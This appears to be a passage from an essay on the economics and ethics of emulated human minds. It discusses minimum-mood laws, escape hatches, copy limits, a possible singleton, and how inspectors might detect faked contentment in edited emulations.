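Neurons are separate cells too, so the argument applies to brains as well as computers. Pearce answers that quantum superpositions, in which many parts of a system form a single physical state, briefly unite them. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that such states would break down much too fast to play any part in thought. In *Raw Hedonism*, Pearce (2012) guesses that the brain runs through about 10¹⁵ of them every second, so each can be extremely brief. If experiments showed that brains don't work this way, separate neurons would be enough to produce a unified mind. The objection to computers would then be much weaker, because having separate parts couldn't by itself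 rule out a unified mind.

Pearce told a conference in 2026 that people should believe this only if experiments confirm it, and years earlier he wrote that his ideas about consciousness "may very well be mistaken". He also notes that Bostrom disagrees with him and takes seriously the idea that minds could arise from computation. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has reached a conclusion like Pearce's by a different argument, about how a computer's parts affect one another. There are many other theories of consciousness, and researchers have not settled on one.

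Uncertainty about whether an emulation is conscious makes little difference to which mood she should have. If there is only a 10% chance that she is conscious, the expected benefit of cheering her up and the expected harm of frightening her both fall to a tenth, so cheering her up is still better. The uncertainty matters much more to a biological person deciding whether to let a scanner destroy her brain, because she would give up a life she certainly experiences and her emulation might feel nothing. It would also matter to a charity choosing between helping emulated lawyers and helping depressed humans.

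### A legal minimum mood

A government could forbid employers to run any worker below hedonic zero, much as it sets a minimum wage, and send inspectors to the data centres. Raising the lawyer from −1 to 0 would reduce her output by about 0.11 a day, or 1%.

A foreign employer who left his workers at −1 could charge 1% less. A tariff could cancel his advantage in the home market but not elsewhere. Employers could also easily move abroad, because they could transfer their emulated workers as large files.

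A minimum mood would be much easier to maintain than a minimum income, because every copy would start with it. Bostrom warns that any scheme that guaranteed emulations an income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, since their numbers could double in days. If they doubled every ten days, there would be 1,024 times as many after 100 days, while an economy that doubled every month would be only about ten times larger. The scheme would then have about a hundredth as much for each emulation.

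Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans for protecting conscious minds with interests outside work. A tax discourages practices that harm such minds but still allows them where they are most profitable. That seems reasonable for leisure or outsourcing, but it is a poor way to deal with misery. A tax of 0.20 a day on workers below zero would persuade the lawyer's employer to cheer her up. But if dread raised another worker's output by 0.53 a day, her employer would pay the tax and keep her frightened. Suffering would continue wherever it was most profitable, so a ban would be better even though it costs more.

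### A way out

Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" that would let emulations choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. Their employers must not be able to block it, so a court or an independent hosting company would need to operate it.

He might not mind if she used the hatch, because he would lose only a few minutes' work and would restart her from a snapshot he had saved that morning, before she decided to leave. For the right to have much effect, it would have to apply to snapshots too. The law could, for example, forbid anyone to run a snapshot again once a certain number of its copies had chosen to end. But then employers would have a strong reason to edit out the wish to leave, or to hire only people who would never use the hatch, so a low number of exits would no longer be reassuring.

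Retirement at a slow speed would be kinder than death, and a lawyer who costs 10 a day to run at full speed would cost only 0.01 at a thousandth of it. But retired copies would accumulate. If an office started a new spur for each of 16 working hours a day and let them all retire, it would have about 1,000 retired spurs after 63 days, and keeping them would cost as much as running another lawyer at full speed.

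### Giving the worker the key

Gómez Emilsson lists seven traits that would let people stay both happy and competitive, including protection against mind control. An emulation's protection depends mostly on the hardware, because whoever controls the computer can usually change what runs on it.

Bostrom mentions a partial safeguard, checking that each copy is identical to the original before running it. The lawyer's copy group could publish a digital fingerprint of an agreed snapshot, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single synapse. The group could then refuse to work for any host whose copies didn't match, and sue one who ran altered copies anyway. This would catch an employer who edited the snapshot, but not one who added a simulated drug after the copy started running. The group couldn't simply check the fingerprint again later, because a running brain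 changes constantly as it learns.

The group might also change without anyone tampering with it. Bostrom points out that ordinary growth, learning and enhancement can produce kinds of people nobody expected, including some who would give up everything else to multiply. A group could prevent this only by banning nearly all experimentation, which he thinks would make the society stagnant.

He also considers how such groups might bargain. Advanced minds may be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by scanning one another's minds and controlling their own motivation. Emulations who cared about happiness could offer to support a likely winner before a conflict was decided, in return for a permanent guarantee. But if the guarantee works by fixing everyone's motives, the people who operate the technology could misuse it in the way the guarantee was meant to prevent.

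### Limiting the number of copies

If the law allowed only 50 emulated lawyers, each would earn 20 a day and have 10 left after running costs. Each could afford a much better mood and some time for the cello. A licensing authority could enforce the limit by registering copies or by controlling the hardware that can run them.

The limit on copying doesn't determine who gets the extra 10. If an employer owns the lawyer, he can keep the money and leave her at −1. The limit helps her only if she also has some claim to her earnings or control over her mood.

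They are also hardest to enforce when they work well, because the temptation to cheat is then greatest. An illegal copy in this market would make a profit of about 10 a day, about 19 times the 0.53 it would make in a market of 95 lawyers. Bostrom doubts that the people most eager to multiply could be kept out of the population from the start. Some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make sure that none of them ever becomes an emulation.

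### A single authority

Bostrom thinks no country with rivals could keep costly protections for long, and that some might abandon them early because they could see themselves falling behind. He concludes that if unregulated competition leads to disaster, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. A singleton might leave most of life alone, subsidise the minds it wanted to protect and ban only the most dangerous kinds. With no outside competitors, it could give up 1% of output, or even 20%, for better moods. It would still have to stop rivals from emerging inside it.

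The danger of a singleton is that it might have the wrong goals. If it cared only about output, its workers would have no freer country to escape to and no prospect that a kinder rival would win. Gómez Emilsson hopes to delay a singleton for as long as possible, although he also fears unrestrained competition. He thinks any acceptable singleton would at least have to care about how minds feel. Bostrom argues that a singleton might be necessary, but treats what anyone should promote now as a separate question.

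In his later book, he sees great value in making sure that somebody could step in if the emulation economy went badly. They would have to act quickly, because a six-month inquiry would last 500 years for workers who run a thousand times faster than humans. Whoever stepped in would probably need to be an emulation running at the same speed, and someone would have to make sure that nobody had edited them.

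### How could an inspector tell?

An engineer could edit what a worker says about her mood, how readily she complains and whether she wants to leave. So an inspector would learn little from hearing every copy of the lawyer say she feels wonderful.

Behaviour that the employer had no reason to edit is better evidence. He may have made her sound cheerful to inspectors without thinking about whether she hums, what she dreams about or how she writes to an old friend. Once he knows that inspectors read the letters, he can change those too. But on Tomasik's functionalist view, a mind that worked exactly like a happy one, inside as well as out, would be happy. A fake must therefore differ from a happy mind somewhere inside, and an inspector can look inside an emulation for that difference.

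She could start with an unedited copy of the lawyer, play her some cello music and then give her a mild shock, recording every neuron both times. She could then search the working copies for the same patterns. Suppose 900 firms have really improved their workers' moods, 100 have changed only what the workers say, and the test catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the honest firms. It would flag 135 firms, and 90 of them, or two thirds, would be guilty. That is much better than interviews, but not good enough to convict anyone without further evidence.

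Firms would also learn to cheat the test. An employer who knew which neurons the test measured could make them fire while cutting their connections to the rest of the brain. And if Pearce is right about computers, the test couldn't show whether an emulation felt anything, because an unconscious emulation would have the same activity as a conscious one.

Unedited copies could also help show whether an edited worker enjoys her work. An inspector could pause a lawyer halfway through her morning, copy her onto independent hardware and reverse the copy's mood edit without touching her memories. The copy would remember the morning but no longer be under the edit's influence, so she could say whether she had enjoyed the work or had only been unable to stop. Her old gloom might make the morning seem worse than it was. To allow for that, the inspector could run the same test on a copy who had spent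 the morning doing something she was known to love before she was edited. This works best when the edit is a simulated drug or a simple setting. If the edit had changed millions of synapses, reversing it might also erase her memory of the morning.

The unedited copy would have to come from a snapshot the employer never controlled. If he had terrorised the lawyer during training and saved the snapshot afterwards, the copy he called unedited would be just as frightened as the others. An independent archive could keep a version of each person from the day of the scan, which would at least show what they were like before anyone employed them.

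Inspectors could often detect suffering without examining every copy. If 1% of ten million copies were suffering, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the only victims were 100 trial copies on which engineers were testing new settings, a sample of that size would have about a 0.3% chance of including any. So inspectors would need access to the engineers' trials as well as the finished workforce.
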